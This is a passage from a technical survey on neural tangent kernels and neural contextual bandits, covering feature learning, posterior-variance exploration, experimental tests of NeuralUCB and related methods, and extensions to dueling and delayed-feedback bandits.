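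The output multiplier of a one-hidden-layer network plays the same role. Suppose the network takes one gradient step with learning rate η on one observation, and its prediction error is of order 1. The input weights w_j of an active unit change by the product of η, the error, the output multiplier and v_j x.

With the NTK multiplier √(2/m) and a fixed η, each w_j changes by order 1/√m, and so does each hidden unit's value. This is the lazy case described earlier, in which the m small changes together alter the output by order 1 while the features barely change.

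If the multiplier is 1/m and the learning rate is proportional to m, the two factors cancel, and each hidden unit's value changes by order 1 at any width. The output again changes by order 1, because it sums m changes of order 1, each multiplied by 1/m.

| | NTK parametrisation | Maximal-update parametrisation |
|---|---|---|
| Output multiplier | √(2/m) | 1/m |
| Learning rate | Fixed | Proportional to m |
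| Initial output | Order 1 | Order 1/√m |
| Change in a hidden unit after one step | Order 1/√m, or 0.01 for m = 10,000 | Order 1 |
| Change in the output after one step | Order 1 | Order 1 |

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, extend the second column to deep networks and call it the maximal-update parametrisation, because every layer changes as much as it can without making training unstable. They also classify all parametrisations that set the multipliers, initial variances and learning rate to powers of the width. If training is stable and changes the function at all, the infinite-width limit either learns features or follows kernel gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but not both. Their proof covers tanh and smooth versions of the ReLU, for training times that do not grow with the width. PyTorch's default scaling belongs to the kernel class,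 because its learning rate must shrink like 1/m for stable training. A network with maximal-update scaling does not approach the NTK as its width grows.

Many practical networks train with adaptive optimisers, which rescale each weight's gradient. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) proves a similar dichotomy between feature learning and lazy training for them, but the lazy limit is a nonlinear version of kernel gradient descent. The formula for the posterior mean may therefore not hold even when such a network is lazy.

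Feature learning also removes the randomness that ensembles rely on. Yang and Hu prove that in any feature-learning limit, the initial output is zero and the trained function is the same for every random initialization. An ensemble of such networks therefore has zero variance at infinite width, even far from the data, and cannot be used to estimate posterior variance.

### Rewards that depend on a few directions

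Whether it helps for a network's features to change during training depends on the reward function. Suppose the reward depends on the d input features only through r combinations of them. In the news problem, a click might depend on one weighted sum of 20 input features, so r = 1.

*Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) studies such rewards when they are polynomials of degree p and the inputs are Gaussian. In the kernel regime, a learner needs on the order of d^p observations, however small r is. Damian and colleagues prove that a trained one-hidden-layer ReLU network needs about d²r + dr^p. With d = 20, r = 2 and p = 4, these expressions give 160,000 and 1,120 observations. The omitted constants matter, since a polynomial of degree 4 in 20 variables has only 10,626 coefficients, but the kernel's requirement still grows much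 faster with d. The trained network also needs only about r^p hidden units, which is 16 here.

The algorithm first subtracts the best linear fit from the rewards. It then takes one large gradient step on the input weights, with a weight decay that exactly cancels their initial values. Each unit's new weight vector is approximately the reward's average matrix of second derivatives times the unit's initial weight vector. This matrix maps every vector into the span of the r relevant directions, so all the units now respond mainly to those directions. The algorithm then trains the output weights on these features.

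The theorem requires the matrix of averaged second derivatives to have rank r, because the first gradient step misses any relevant direction in which they average to zero. For a class of polynomials of this kind, Damian and colleagues give a partly heuristic argument that any network trained by gradient descent needs at least d^(p/2) observations, which is still fewer than the d^p the kernel needs.

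Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) lower the count further in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*. They prove that about d observations are enough if the first layer trains for a few steps instead of one. Each step multiplies the weights by roughly the same matrix, which suppresses noise, but too many steps would leave only the strongest direction. The best number of steps grows like √(log d). The result assumes noise-free rewards and a loss function suited to the target, and the count is close to d only when d is very large. If the strongest direction is twice as strong as the weakest, the exponent on d in the theorem is 1.96 at d = 20 and still 1.55 at d = 10,000.

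For a reward with r = 1, the difficulty of learning depends on the function's shape along its one direction. The function's information exponent is the degree of the first non-constant term in its expansion in Hermite polynomials, the standard polynomial basis for Gaussian inputs. The generative exponent is the lowest information exponent that can be reached by transforming the rewards. According to *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025), the learning rate determines which exponent sets the number of observations gradient descent needs. For a Hermite polynomial of degree 4, the information exponent is 4 and the generative exponent is 2. Ordinary online gradient descent then needs about d³ observations, while versions that use each observation twice need about d.

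*Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) shows that a trained network can reach the best known rate for the number of observations needed, d raised to half the generative exponent. In simulations with a generative exponent of 4, that number grew like d². The network had only 15 hidden units, but its activation function was a Hermite polynomial of degree 4, chosen to match the exponent, which a bandit learner would not know in advance.

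*Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) finds that learned features generalise better than fixed ones in some regimes and worse in others.

### Bandits that look for the relevant directions

Two lines of work bring this advantage to sequential decisions, both without an NTK variance. *Sparse Nonparametric Contextual Bandits* (Flynn, Olkhovskaya and Rognon-Vael, 2025) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features from an infinite family, such as all possible hidden units. Its learner uses a variant of Thompson sampling whose prior favours sums with few terms. When the reward is a single hidden unit, the regret is of order √(KdT log T). With K = 10 options, d = 20 input features and T = 1,000,000 rounds, the average regret is about 0.05 per round, ignoring constants. The best NTK bound gives 0.71, and it does not cover a single hidden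 unit when d ≥ 3. Flynn and colleagues prove that the factor √K is unavoidable.

Dey, Bhore and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimal Regret for Single Index Bandits*, study rewards that are an unknown smooth function of the context's projection onto one unknown direction. They assume that contexts are independent draws from a known density. The learner first chooses at random, multiplies each reward by a vector computed from the density, and averages the results. By Stein's identity, this average points in the relevant direction. The learner then projects every option onto that direction, sorts the projections into about T^(1/3) bins, where T is the number of rounds, and runs an ordinary UCB rule on the bins. The regret is of order T^(2/3) up to logarithms, and no algorithm can do better. The exponent does not depend on the number of features d, but the random phase lasts about d²T^(2/3) rounds. With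 20 features, the random phase is longer than the whole run unless T exceeds 64 million.

### What a fixed variance cannot learn

These learners use rewards to decide which differences between inputs matter. The NTK posterior variance cannot do this because it depends on the inputs but not the rewards. For example, inputs might have 20 features, with a reward that depends only on the first. The learner has observed 18 unit vectors, each with a first feature of 0.5 and a noiseless reward of 1. The vectors formed by their other 19 features are mutually orthogonal. A new input also has a first feature of 0.5, and its other 19 features form a vector orthogonal to all 18 earlier ones.

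The reward at the new input is also 1. Any two of these inputs have a cosine of 0.25, so their covariance under the one-hidden-layer ReLU kernel is 0.598. The posterior mean at the new input is 0.88, a reasonable prediction, but the variance has fallen only from 2 to 1.47. The learner can reduce it further only by collecting more data along the 19 irrelevant directions. A UCB rule does much of its exploring there because the kernel treats all directions alike.

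NeuralUCB partly avoids this because it computes gradients at the current weights, which depend on past rewards. If the network learns that only the first feature matters, its gradients at the new input and the old ones become more alike and the variance falls. But any such change counts as an error in the regret proof, so the theorem is informative only when this useful effect is negligible.

### Theories in which the kernel adapts

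A theory of posterior variance for networks that learn features would need a kernel that depends on the rewards. Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito (2026), in *Beyond NNGP*, derive one for Bayesian networks, whose weights follow a posterior distribution instead of a training run. They weight the data more heavily as the network gets wider, so that the data can still shift the kernel in the limit. Let C be a possible covariance matrix of the last hidden layer's features, restricted to the training inputs. The posterior selects the C that minimises

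cost(C) + ½ yᵀ(C + I)⁻¹y.

One term measures how unlikely the kernel C is in a random network, and it is zero for the NNGP kernel. The other is small when C makes the observed rewards easy to fit. Papagiannouli and colleagues prove that the selected kernel differs from the NNGP kernel unless all the rewards are zero.

It is easier to get a prediction than a variance from this theory, because the posterior collapses onto a single function as the width grows. With 128 hidden units and six training points, the posterior standard deviation at one test input was 0.187, compared with 1.977 under the usual scaling. Most of this gap arises because the theory divides all outputs by √m, where m is the width, and that alone would reduce 1.977 to 0.175. The experiments use one-dimensional inputs, and the paper gives no regret bound.

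In a simpler group of theories, the data only rescale the kernel. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) finds that rescaling explains most of the gap between finite Bayesian networks and the infinite-width kernel, in networks with up to ten hidden layers. According to *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025), earlier theories of this type already matched the test error of fully connected networks on standard image data sets. Putting the rescaled kernel into the ordinary formula gives a usable variance. Rescaling would correct error bars that are too wide or too narrow everywhere, but it scales every direction by the same factor. In the example with 18 observations, 74% of the prior variance remains at the new input whatever constant multiplies the kernel.

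Fuller theories adapt every entry of the kernel. *Lecture notes* (2026) derives these corrections for the NNGP kernel, and *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) computes adapted kernels between training and test points, which a learner needs for prediction. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) bounds the test error using a kernel that follows the network through training. For a polynomial reward of degree p that depends on one direction, the bound requires about d^(e/2+2) observations, where e is the information exponent, compared with d^p for a fixed kernel. These counts are equal when p = e = 4, so the bound shows an advantage only for higher degrees.

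Such a bound concerns the average error over random inputs, but a UCB rule needs a bound at each option, including options unlike most of the data. The error bars can also be too narrow if the learner uses the rewards to select the kernel and then computes σ as if the kernel had been fixed in advance, because this uses the same rewards twice. A valid interval would have to hold for every kernel the rewards might have selected, and none of these theories provides such an interval for adaptively collected data.

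### Where the kernel regime holds

The kernel approximation works most clearly for shallow networks with few observations. Mosig García and colleagues trained 100 networks with one hidden layer of 700 or 1,000 sigmoid units on two data points, and the trained functions agreed well with the Gaussian process predicted by the theory. The variance of that process is the variance of an ensemble, not the NTK posterior variance. Wenger and colleagues trained a shallow network on a sequence of tasks with rotated handwritten digits, and its weights moved less, relative to their initial length, as the width grew. This is a weaker test than their gradient criterion, but the result fits the theory and suggests that laziness in this sense also occurs beyond tiny data sets.

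A strong penalty for moving away from the initial weights also helps, as the results of Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues on penalised training show. For the 100-unit network in the previous section, raising the penalty s² from 1 to 100 cuts the bound on weight movement after 1,000 rounds from 6.3 to 0.63, about a tenth of the initial length. But s² is also the noise variance the learner assumes for each click. Assuming a variance of 100, when the real one is at most 0.25, makes it learn very slowly.

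Scaling up the output avoids this problem and keeps the network lazy at any width, so the kernel approximation holds, but the features then stay fixed and predictions can get worse. When Chizat and colleagues scaled up the output of convolutional networks for image recognition, accuracy fell to a level that some classical linear methods match.

Fine-tuning is a better compromise because the features can come from earlier training. Damian and colleagues prove that after pre-training on about d²r observations of one task, a network can learn a second task with the same relevant directions from about r^p observations, regardless of d. The second stage retrains only the output weights, so the previous section's confidence bounds for fixed features apply at any width if the reward is linear in the pre-trained features. The advantage depends on pre-training outside the kernel regime, since Yang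 and Hu show that in the NTK limit, pre-training is no better than a random start for this kind of transfer.

Pre-trained features are rarely perfect. *Contextual Bandit Optimization with Pre-Trained Neural Networks* (2025) measures their misfit by ε_0 and proves a regret bound of order ε_0 √D KT + (KT)^(4/5), where D is the number of features in the last layer, K is the number of options and T is the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, with ten options and 100 features, the first term is below T only if ε_0 is below 0.01. The second term equals T at 10,000 rounds and falls to about 0.4T at a million.

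The kernel approximation is harder to justify when all the weights of a large network are fine-tuned. When Wenger and colleagues trained convolutional networks on a sequence of image tasks, the weights still moved substantially, even in networks wider than those in common use. Networks trained for only a few passes over each task forgot less as width increased, as the lazy theory predicts, but mainly because the wider networks had learned less.

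## How do NTK-based exploration rules perform in experiments?

The regret theorems for neural bandits require networks and multipliers far larger than practical ones, so only experiments can show whether the NTK variance helps a network of ordinary size. The variance can rank inputs by novelty, with σ(x) larger where the prediction is more likely to be wrong. It can also give an interval with known coverage, such as μ(x) ± 2σ(x), which then contains the true value in a known share of cases. If the errors are normal, halving every σ leaves the ranking unchanged but lowers this interval's coverage from 95% to 68%. A UCB rule weighs β_t σ_t(x) against differences in predicted reward, so the ratios between the standard deviations matter, but a well-chosen β_t can correct their overall scale.

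### The original NeuralUCB tests

Zhou and colleagues tested NeuralUCB in 2020 on simulated rewards over 10,000 rounds, with four options per round and 20 features per option. They drew each feature vector x at random from the unit ball and used three reward functions, 10(aᵀx)², ‖Ax‖² and cos(3aᵀx), where the vector a and the matrix A are random. The noise had variance 1, and the network had one hidden layer of 20 units. They also turned four classification data sets, including forest cover types and handwritten digits, into bandits with 15,000 rounds, using a network with 100 hidden units. In each round the learner receives an example, picks a class and loses 1 if the class is wrong.

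Zhou and colleagues used a constant exploration multiplier, which they chose by grid search from 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. On the classification datasets, they kept only the diagonal of Z. The network for the digits has 784,100 weights, so the full matrix would need about 2.5 terabytes.

Over ten runs, NeuralUCB had much lower average regret than a linear UCB rule. It also beat an ε-greedy learner with the same network, a comparison that isolates the contribution of σ_t. The grid for ε went down to 0.001, or about ten random choices in 10,000 rounds, so NeuralUCB also beat an almost greedy learner. Ten networks trained on resampled data came close to NeuralUCB on some data sets but required more computation.

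NeuralUCB also beat NeuralUCB_0, the variant that predicts from frozen initial gradients. This fits the results on feature learning in the previous section, since two of the three simulated rewards depend on a single direction. But the comparison put the fixed kernel at a disadvantage, because a network with 20 hidden units supplies only 420 random features, a crude approximation to the NTK. On the classification sets, NeuralUCB_0 also used the diagonal matrix.

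These results do not test the regret theorem, because the experiments do not meet its conditions:

- With 40,000 contexts and 420 weights, the rewards are in general not a linear function of the initial gradients, which is the first step of the proof.
- The theorem requires s² ≥ 1, but the grid for the classification sets ran from 0.0001 to 0.1.
- The theorem assumes expected rewards between 0 and 1, but ‖Ax‖² averages about 18.
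- The theorem's multiplier grows with t and contains large corrections for finite width. A tuned constant contains neither.

The grid search also gives the learner information it would not have in practice. A full search over the three grids for the classification sets covers 128 settings, or 1.9 million rounds, to tune a 15,000-round run. The reported results leave out the regret from the other 127 settings. The tests show that σ_t from a small trained network can guide exploration once its scale has been tuned, but they don't measure coverage.

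### Setting the multiplier by theory, search or likelihood

Wenger and colleagues ran the missing test, using the multiplier from the theorem. They used six classification data sets with 2 to 26 classes and a network with two hidden layers, which they retrained every 100 rounds. They computed the standard deviations with a Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation at the trained weights. They repeated every run with five random seeds.

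The theoretical multiplier had higher regret than every other method except random choice, and on several data sets the two were about equal. The learner explored almost all the time, as expected with such a large multiplier. A network with 1,024 units per layer did no better than one with 100, because the width enters the formula's corrections through the factor √(log m)/m^(1/6), which falls only from 1.00 to 0.83. On the one data set where Wenger and colleagues compared PyTorch's default parametrisation with the NTK parametrisation, the results were very similar.

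The best of the constants 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 was 0.01, which a learner could not have known without running all four. Because 0.01 was the smallest value tested and the comparison did not include a greedy learner, it is unclear how much the variance contributed. These data sets may need very little exploration.

A learner can instead fit the scale to the rewards it has already seen. The marginal likelihood is the probability density that the Gaussian process assigns to all the observed rewards together. Suppose we multiply both the kernel and the noise variance by a constant c. Up to terms without c, the logarithm of the marginal likelihood is

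−yᵀ(K_n + s²I)⁻¹y/(2c) − (n/2) log c,

which is largest at c = yᵀ(K_n + s²I)⁻¹y/n. The posterior mean does not change, and every σ grows by the factor √c, which therefore acts as an exploration multiplier. Wenger and colleagues adjusted the prior variance of the weights, which plays nearly the same role, and set β_t = 1. Whether they refitted this variance after training or during it, the regret was close to that of the best constant.

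The error bars now depend on the rewards. If k(x, x) = 2, s² = 0.1 and the first reward is 50, then √c is 34.5 and the error bars widen accordingly. The fit can also make them too narrow. If all the rewards so far are zero, the formula gives c = 0 and the learner stops exploring.

A good fit does not guarantee coverage either. For a fixed function of norm B observed without noise, yᵀK_n⁻¹y is at most B², so the fitted multiplier √c is at most B/√n. With B = 1 and 10,000 observations, √c is at most 0.01, while the worst-case interval |f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ Bσ(x) uses a multiplier of 1. The marginal likelihood fits the scale of a typical draw from the Gaussian process, whereas the regret theorems for fixed functions use worst-case bounds.

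### Exact kernels without a network

Lisicki, Afkanpour and Taylor (2021), in *Empirical Analysis of Representation Learning and Exploration in Neural Kernel Bandits*, replaced the network with exactly computed infinite-width kernels. They gave each action its own Gaussian process, fitted only to the rounds in which the learner had chosen that action. They compared this method with neural-linear bandits, which train a finite network and compute uncertainty only for its last layer. They used seven data sets, with 5,000 rounds and ten runs each, and did not tune the settings for each data set.

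The table gives the average total reward with Thompson sampling for the shallower of the two architectures tested. The last column shows a version of the neural-linear method that stores only part of its data.

| Data set | Exact neural kernels | Neural-linear | Neural-linear, limited memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covertype (forest types) | 3,402 | 2,698 | 2,745 |
| Census (occupations) | 3,152 | 2,557 | 2,726 |
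| Jester (joke ratings) | 16,779 | 12,552 | 14,333 |
| Adult (income) | 4,119 | 3,970 | 4,044 |
| Statlog (Space Shuttle) | 4,720 | 4,771 | 4,816 |
| Financial (stock returns) | 4,407 | 4,358 | 4,485 |
| Mushroom (edible or poisonous) | 4,052 | 11,111 | 10,962 |

Exact kernels did best on four of the seven data sets, with large gains on three. They failed on the mushroom data, where the standard deviation between runs (4,974) was larger than the average reward. A single kernel model shared by all actions did considerably better on that data, but much worse on covertype and jester.

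The gains on covertype are compatible with Zhou and colleagues' finding that trained networks beat frozen features. Their frozen features came from small random networks with a diagonal matrix, whereas Lisicki and colleagues used the full infinite-width kernel, on only 5,000 observations. These data sets also don't test the NTK posterior variance, because Lisicki and colleagues used the penalised version of the variance across trained networks, which they chose because it did best in preliminary runs.

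Lisicki and colleagues extended a simulated problem called the wheel to separate the quality of the uncertainty from the quality of the learned representation. Contexts are points in a disc. Within a radius δ of the centre, a safe action gives an average reward of 1.2 and the others give 1. Farther out, one action gives 50, and which one depends on the position. If the contexts are uniform over the disc and δ = 0.99, only about 100 of 5,000 rounds offer the large reward, so the learner has to explore to find it. In the extended version, the contexts first pass through a random five-layer network, which distorts the disc more as its weight scale increases. Raising δ makes exploration harder, and raising the weight scale makes the reward function harder to learn.

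The score was the share of outer contexts where the learner picked the right action. The NTK-GP posterior variance did best on average, especially with Thompson sampling and on the harder problems. The NNGP posterior variance often came next, and the variance of an ordinary deep ensemble did much worse. All the methods failed at δ = 0.99. A different variance did best on the classification sets, which Lisicki and colleagues attribute to how little exploration those sets need.

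Part of the NTK-GP's lead may simply come from more exploration. Every method used the same exploration constant, and the NTK-GP has the largest variance, so its learner explored more. In the earlier example with two inputs 60 degrees apart, its standard deviation is 1.55 times that of an ensemble. An ensemble with a larger multiplier might have closed some of the gap. The comparison between UCB and Thompson sampling has a similar problem, because in the published pseudocode UCB adds 0.22 standard deviations to the prediction, whereas Thompson sampling draws from a distribution 0.71 standard deviations wide.

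Lisicki and colleagues also tried a Student's t-process, which rescales the posterior variance by

(ν − 2 + yᵀ(K_n + s²I)⁻¹y)/(ν − 2 + n),

where ν is the number of degrees of freedom (not the noise scale). This is close to the marginal-likelihood value of c, but ν pulls it towards 1. With their choice of ν = 12, ten zero rewards would halve the variance, where the marginal likelihood would reduce it to zero. They leave a closer comparison with the Gaussian process to future work.

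### A newer comparison on the last layer

*Variance-Aware Linear UCB with Deep Representation for Neural Contextual Bandits* (Bui, Mallada and Liu, 2025) compares NeuralUCB and NeuralTS with methods that explore only in the last layer. The experiments use the three simulated reward functions of Zhou and colleagues, with 10,000 rounds and ten seeds, as well as classification datasets and CIFAR-10 images. The paper's own method applies a UCB rule to the last layer and gives less weight to observations it estimates to be noisier. For rewards between 0 and 1 with predicted value P, it uses the upper bound P(1 − P) as its estimate of the variance. A lower limit on this estimate, 0.05 when the last layer has 20 features, keeps a few observations with low estimated noise from dominating. With this limit, a click with predicted probability 0.01 gets five times the weight of one with probability 0.5.

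Bui and colleagues report that their method has lower regret and better calibration than the other methods, and needs about as much computation as ordinary last-layer methods. Calibration here means that the predicted uncertainty matches the errors, so this study examines coverage as well as regret, unlike most bandit studies. The result is evidence against the idea that a bandit learner needs uncertainty for all the weights, but the comparison doesn't test that idea in isolation because the new method also weights the observations differently.

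### Ranking molecules by novelty

The most direct tests of the variance come from studies outside bandits that compute the empirical NTK at the trained weights of networks used in practice. *AdaptNTK* does this for networks that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. The training data come from quantum-mechanical calculations, each of which takes a lot of computation, so it helps to choose the most informative configurations. The method compresses each gradient vector with a random projection and uses the result in the gradient form of the posterior variance. Compressed vectors of length 128 worked about as well as vectors of length 2,048.

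The study tested whether σ ranks held-out configurations of small molecules by the size of their force errors, where a rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking. It also measured calibration error, the mismatch between the predicted and actual size of the errors, after fitting two parameters to correct the scale.

| Method | Rank correlation with error | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical NTK, one network | 0.68 | 0.0125 |
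| Ensemble of three networks | 0.64 | 0.0153 |
| Gaussian fitted to weights visited in training | 0.46 | 0.0476 |
| Random removal of units (dropout) | 0.35 | 0.0105 |
| Network that predicts its own uncertainty | 0.30 | 0.0238 |

Dropout had the best calibration but one of the worst rankings, so rescaling can correct the size of the error bars without making them useful for choosing data. The NTK's lead over the ensemble is small, and an ensemble of three networks is weak because, by the formula given earlier for wide networks, its variance estimate has a relative standard deviation of 100% for a single output.

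The NTK variance has an advantage when a learner selects a batch of inputs before seeing any results. Since the variance does not depend on the rewards, the learner can update it after each selection without retraining the network:

new σ²(x) = σ²(x) − C(x, x′)²/(s² + σ²(x′)),

where x′ is the input just selected and C(x, x′) is the posterior covariance between the two. Near-duplicates of x′ lose most of their variance, so the learner does not fill its batch with them.

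On a data set of chemical reactions, training sets grew to 1,000 configurations in batches of 50. NTK-based selection with updates within each batch gave a final force error of about 1.2 kcal/mol/Å. The error was about 3 without those updates and about 4 with the ensemble. The whole procedure took 2,423 seconds with NTK-based selection and updates, compared with 6,225 for the ensemble. Random selection did worse than all three, but the study did not include methods designed to choose diverse batches.

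These experiments test how well σ ranks inputs. The setting suits ranking because a learner whose only goal is accurate prediction can always choose the input with the largest σ. Rescaling σ doesn't change that choice if s² is scaled to match.

### Coverage in weather forecasts

In *Scalable Uncertainty Quantification for Extreme Weather Forecasting via Empirical Neural Tangent Kernels*, Miñoza, Laylo and Ibañez (2026) added error bars to four existing AI weather models without retraining them, and tested the bars' coverage on 100 dates in 2021 that preceded floods, storms and other disasters. Forecasts ran from 6 hours to 5 days ahead. The kernel used only the features of each model's last layer.

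The raw 90% intervals were far too narrow and typically contained the truth much less often, for example 50% of the time. Miñoza and colleagues then fitted a scale for each weather variable and forecast length, which raised coverage for temperature to between 89% and 91% in all four models. This scale serves the same purpose as a constant β_t. However, a weather forecaster can fit it to past forecasts with known outcomes, while a bandit learner observes outcomes only for the options it chose.

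Once the scale is fitted, coverage is a weak test of σ itself. Conformal prediction also reached about 90% coverage, although it uses one fixed width per variable, taken from past errors, and so cannot rank dates by uncertainty. For Pangu-Weather, one of the weather models, coverage was 91% even though a numerical instability pushed the average σ above 35,000. The rank correlation between σ and the actual errors was between 0.25 and 0.33 for the best model and lower, but still positive, for the other three. Miñoza and colleagues report narrower intervals than conformal prediction in 81% of the valid comparisons, but they picked the better of two versions of their method for each comparison.

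The number of kernel directions kept also mattered. In one model, using all 100 directions available from the 100 dates removed 92% of the prior variance, which left little difference between a tropical cyclone and an ordinary day. Keeping ten or fewer removed less than 15%. This restored the contrast, but only by ignoring most of the information in the data about the remaining directions, so the resulting variance is larger than the posterior variance for the full last-layer kernel.

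### A fit with a known answer

Uncertainty estimates can be checked in a simulation because, unlike in a real forecast, the true function is known. In *Faithful Uncertainties in ML-Based Inverse Problems*, Elmer, Krippendorf and Ubiali (2026) started from a known function that describes the difference between up and down quarks in the proton, and simulated 248 measurements of it with realistic, correlated errors. They tried to recover the function with Gaussian processes, ensembles of networks and the empirical NTK of a single network.

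One experiment compared Gaussian processes built from the NTK at three points in training, each conditioned on the data with the network's current output as the prior mean. At the random initial weights, the prediction fell well below the true function and missed its peak. Most of the eventual improvement came with the kernel from 100 passes through the data. After 5,000 passes, the prediction was only slightly better, but the error bars outside the range of the data were narrower. Part of that narrowing may be spurious, because the Gaussian process reuses the data that shaped the network's output and kernel.

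To check the size of the uncertainty, Elmer and colleagues divide the error of the average prediction along each independent direction of the predicted covariance by the predicted standard deviation, then take the root mean square. A value near 1 means the errors are as large as predicted, and a larger value means overconfidence. The check is fairly loose for a single simulated data set, because with seven independent directions any value between 0.49 and 1.51 is compatible with correct uncertainty at the 95% level.

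Methods with similar predictions gave markedly different uncertainty estimates, and their calibration depended on both the interval width at each point and the predicted correlations between points. Of these, a UCB rule uses only the interval width at each option, so wrong correlations affect it only through later updates. Thompson sampling that draws a whole reward function uses the correlations in every choice, so checking pointwise coverage would miss some of its errors.

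## Does the bound hold for preferences, delayed feedback and long-run value?

The guarantees so far assume that the learner tries one option and immediately sees a noisy version of its reward. In practice, people may only say which of two options they prefer, their answers may arrive late, and an action may produce rewards many steps later. The confidence interval still holds for preferences and delayed answers, but with a larger multiplier. For long-run value, it requires a stronger smoothness assumption, and under the most common training method the posterior variance no longer measures the prediction error.

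### Learning from comparisons

*Neural Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner that picks two options x and x′ each round and observes only which one a person prefers. The person prefers x with probability ψ(f(x) − f(x′)), where f is the reward function and ψ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the link function. If the reward of x is 1 higher than that of x′, the person prefers x 73% of the time.

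Adding a constant to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the data carry information only about differences in reward. The network still predicts one reward per option, but it trains on the predicted difference, with a cross-entropy loss and the usual penalty s² on distance from the initial weights. The gradient difference Δ = g(x) − g(x′) therefore replaces the single gradient:

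σ²(x, x′) = (s²/ζ) ΔᵀZ⁻¹Δ/m, where Z = (s²/ζ)I + Σ_i Δ_iΔ_iᵀ/m.

Here Δ_i is the gradient difference of the pair in round i, with all gradients taken at the initial weights, and ζ is the smallest slope of ψ over the reward differences that can occur. This expression is the posterior variance of f(x) − f(x′) for an NTK-GP that observes differences with noise variance s²/ζ. Under the one-hidden-layer ReLU kernel, as the number of comparisons between two options 60 degrees apart grows without limit, the variance of their reward difference falls from 2.12 to 0, but the variance of each option's own reward falls only from 2 to 1.47.

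The algorithm, NDB-UCB, first picks the option x₁ with the highest predicted reward. It then picks as the opponent the option x₂ that maximises the predicted reward plus β σ(x, x₁). If x₁ and x₂ are the same option, the learner is confident that no other option is better.

To prove the bound, let w = βσ(x₂, x₁), and let e ≥ 0 be the amount by which the prediction for x₁ exceeds that for x₂. If the confidence intervals hold, the best option beats x₁ by at most w − e, because x₂ had the highest score. Option x₁ beats x₂ by at most w + e. The best option therefore beats x₂ by at most 2w, and the average loss over the two options is at most 1.5w. The information-gain argument then bounds the sum of these losses over rounds.

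Let Γ be the log-determinant of the kernel matrix over all pairs of options in all rounds, with noise variance s²/ζ. (Verma and colleagues call this the effective dimension, without dividing by a logarithm.) The multiplier is

β = S + √ζ/s + √(Γ + 2 log(1/δ))/(s√ζ),

where S is the norm parameter of NeuralUCB. Since σ also contains a factor 1/√ζ, the noise part of the interval grows like 1/ζ. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, differences reach 2, where the logistic slope is 0.105, so 1/ζ is 9.5. If differences could reach 6, it would be about 405. A person then prefers the better option 99.8% of the time, and a tiny error in the estimated probability corresponds to a large error in the difference.

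The regret bound is of order Γ√T/ζ up to logarithms. It is sublinear only if Γ grows more slowly than √T, and this condition fails for ReLU networks when contexts spread over the sphere. Verma and colleagues expect Γ to exceed its counterpart in ordinary neural bandits because it covers more vectors, but any increase is small when Kζ is close to 1. The sum of ΔΔᵀ over all pairs in a round is at most K times the sum of ggᵀ over the K options, so Γ is at most the ordinary log-determinant with the kernel matrix multiplied by Kζ. With ten options and ζ = 0.105, that factor is 1.05.

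### Width and unequal noise

The width condition is harder to meet when feedback comes as comparisons. *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (Oh, Park and Paik, 2025) puts the width required by Verma and colleagues at T¹⁴, or 10⁵⁶ units for 10,000 rounds. The linearisation error in round t is of order t^(4/3)/m^(1/6), which sums to T^(7/3)/m^(1/6) over T rounds, and keeping that sum below 1 requires m of order T¹⁴. The exponent is partly due to a loose bound, since the corresponding error for NeuralUCB grows only like t^(2/3), which would give T¹⁰.

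Oh and colleagues reduce the requirement to T⁶ by measuring uncertainty only with the last layer's features. Ridge regression has an explicit solution whose length is easy to bound, but cross-entropy does not, so they improve a bound over several rounds to prove that the last layer's weights stay within a constant length. Their theorem also assumes that the true reward is linear in some d-dimensional feature map.

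Their method divides each comparison's loss by an estimate of P(1 − P), the variance of the outcome when the first option wins with probability P. The regret bound becomes d√(Σ_t P_t(1 − P_t)) + √(dT), up to logarithms. This improves on d√T at most modestly, because with rewards between −1 and 1 the variance lies between 0.105 and 0.25, and the square root of the sum therefore lies between 0.32√T and 0.5√T. A successful learner ends up comparing options of nearly equal reward, so the variance of its comparisons approaches 0.25.

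The weighting may not improve the estimates either. Close comparisons have the noisiest outcomes, but the link function is also steepest there, so each one gives a more precise estimate of the reward difference. The variance of that estimate is about 1/(P(1 − P)), which is 4 at P = 0.5 and 9.5 at P = 0.88. Ordinary maximum likelihood already gives close comparisons more influence, and dividing by the variance removes that extra influence. Oh and colleagues nevertheless report lower regret than earlier methods on simulated and real data.

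### Preferences that arrive late or never

In Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback*, each preference arrives after a random delay, and the learner discards it if the delay exceeds W rounds. The probability ρ that a preference arrives in time is known and doesn't depend on which option the person preferred. Until a preference arrives, the learner records 0, the same value it uses for a preference for the second option. To compensate, it records a preference for the first option as 1/ρ instead of 1. If ρ = 0.8 and the person prefers the first option with probability 0.7, the learner eventually records 1.25 in 56% of rounds and 0 in the rest, which averages 0.7.

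The posterior variance does not depend on outcomes, so the learner updates Z as soon as it chooses a pair. This stops it from repeating the same comparison while it waits for the outcome. But Z also counts comparisons whose outcomes never arrive, so σ is too small and the multiplier must be larger to compensate.

Wang and colleagues prove a regret bound of order WΓ√T/(ρζ), up to logarithms. The factor 1/ρ comes from the noisier records. The window W enters because preferences from the last W rounds may still be pending. The proof adds the effect of W to √Γ, so the product in the final bound is a loose simplification. The printed algorithm omits the delay terms from its multiplier, so its intervals are narrower than those in the theorem.

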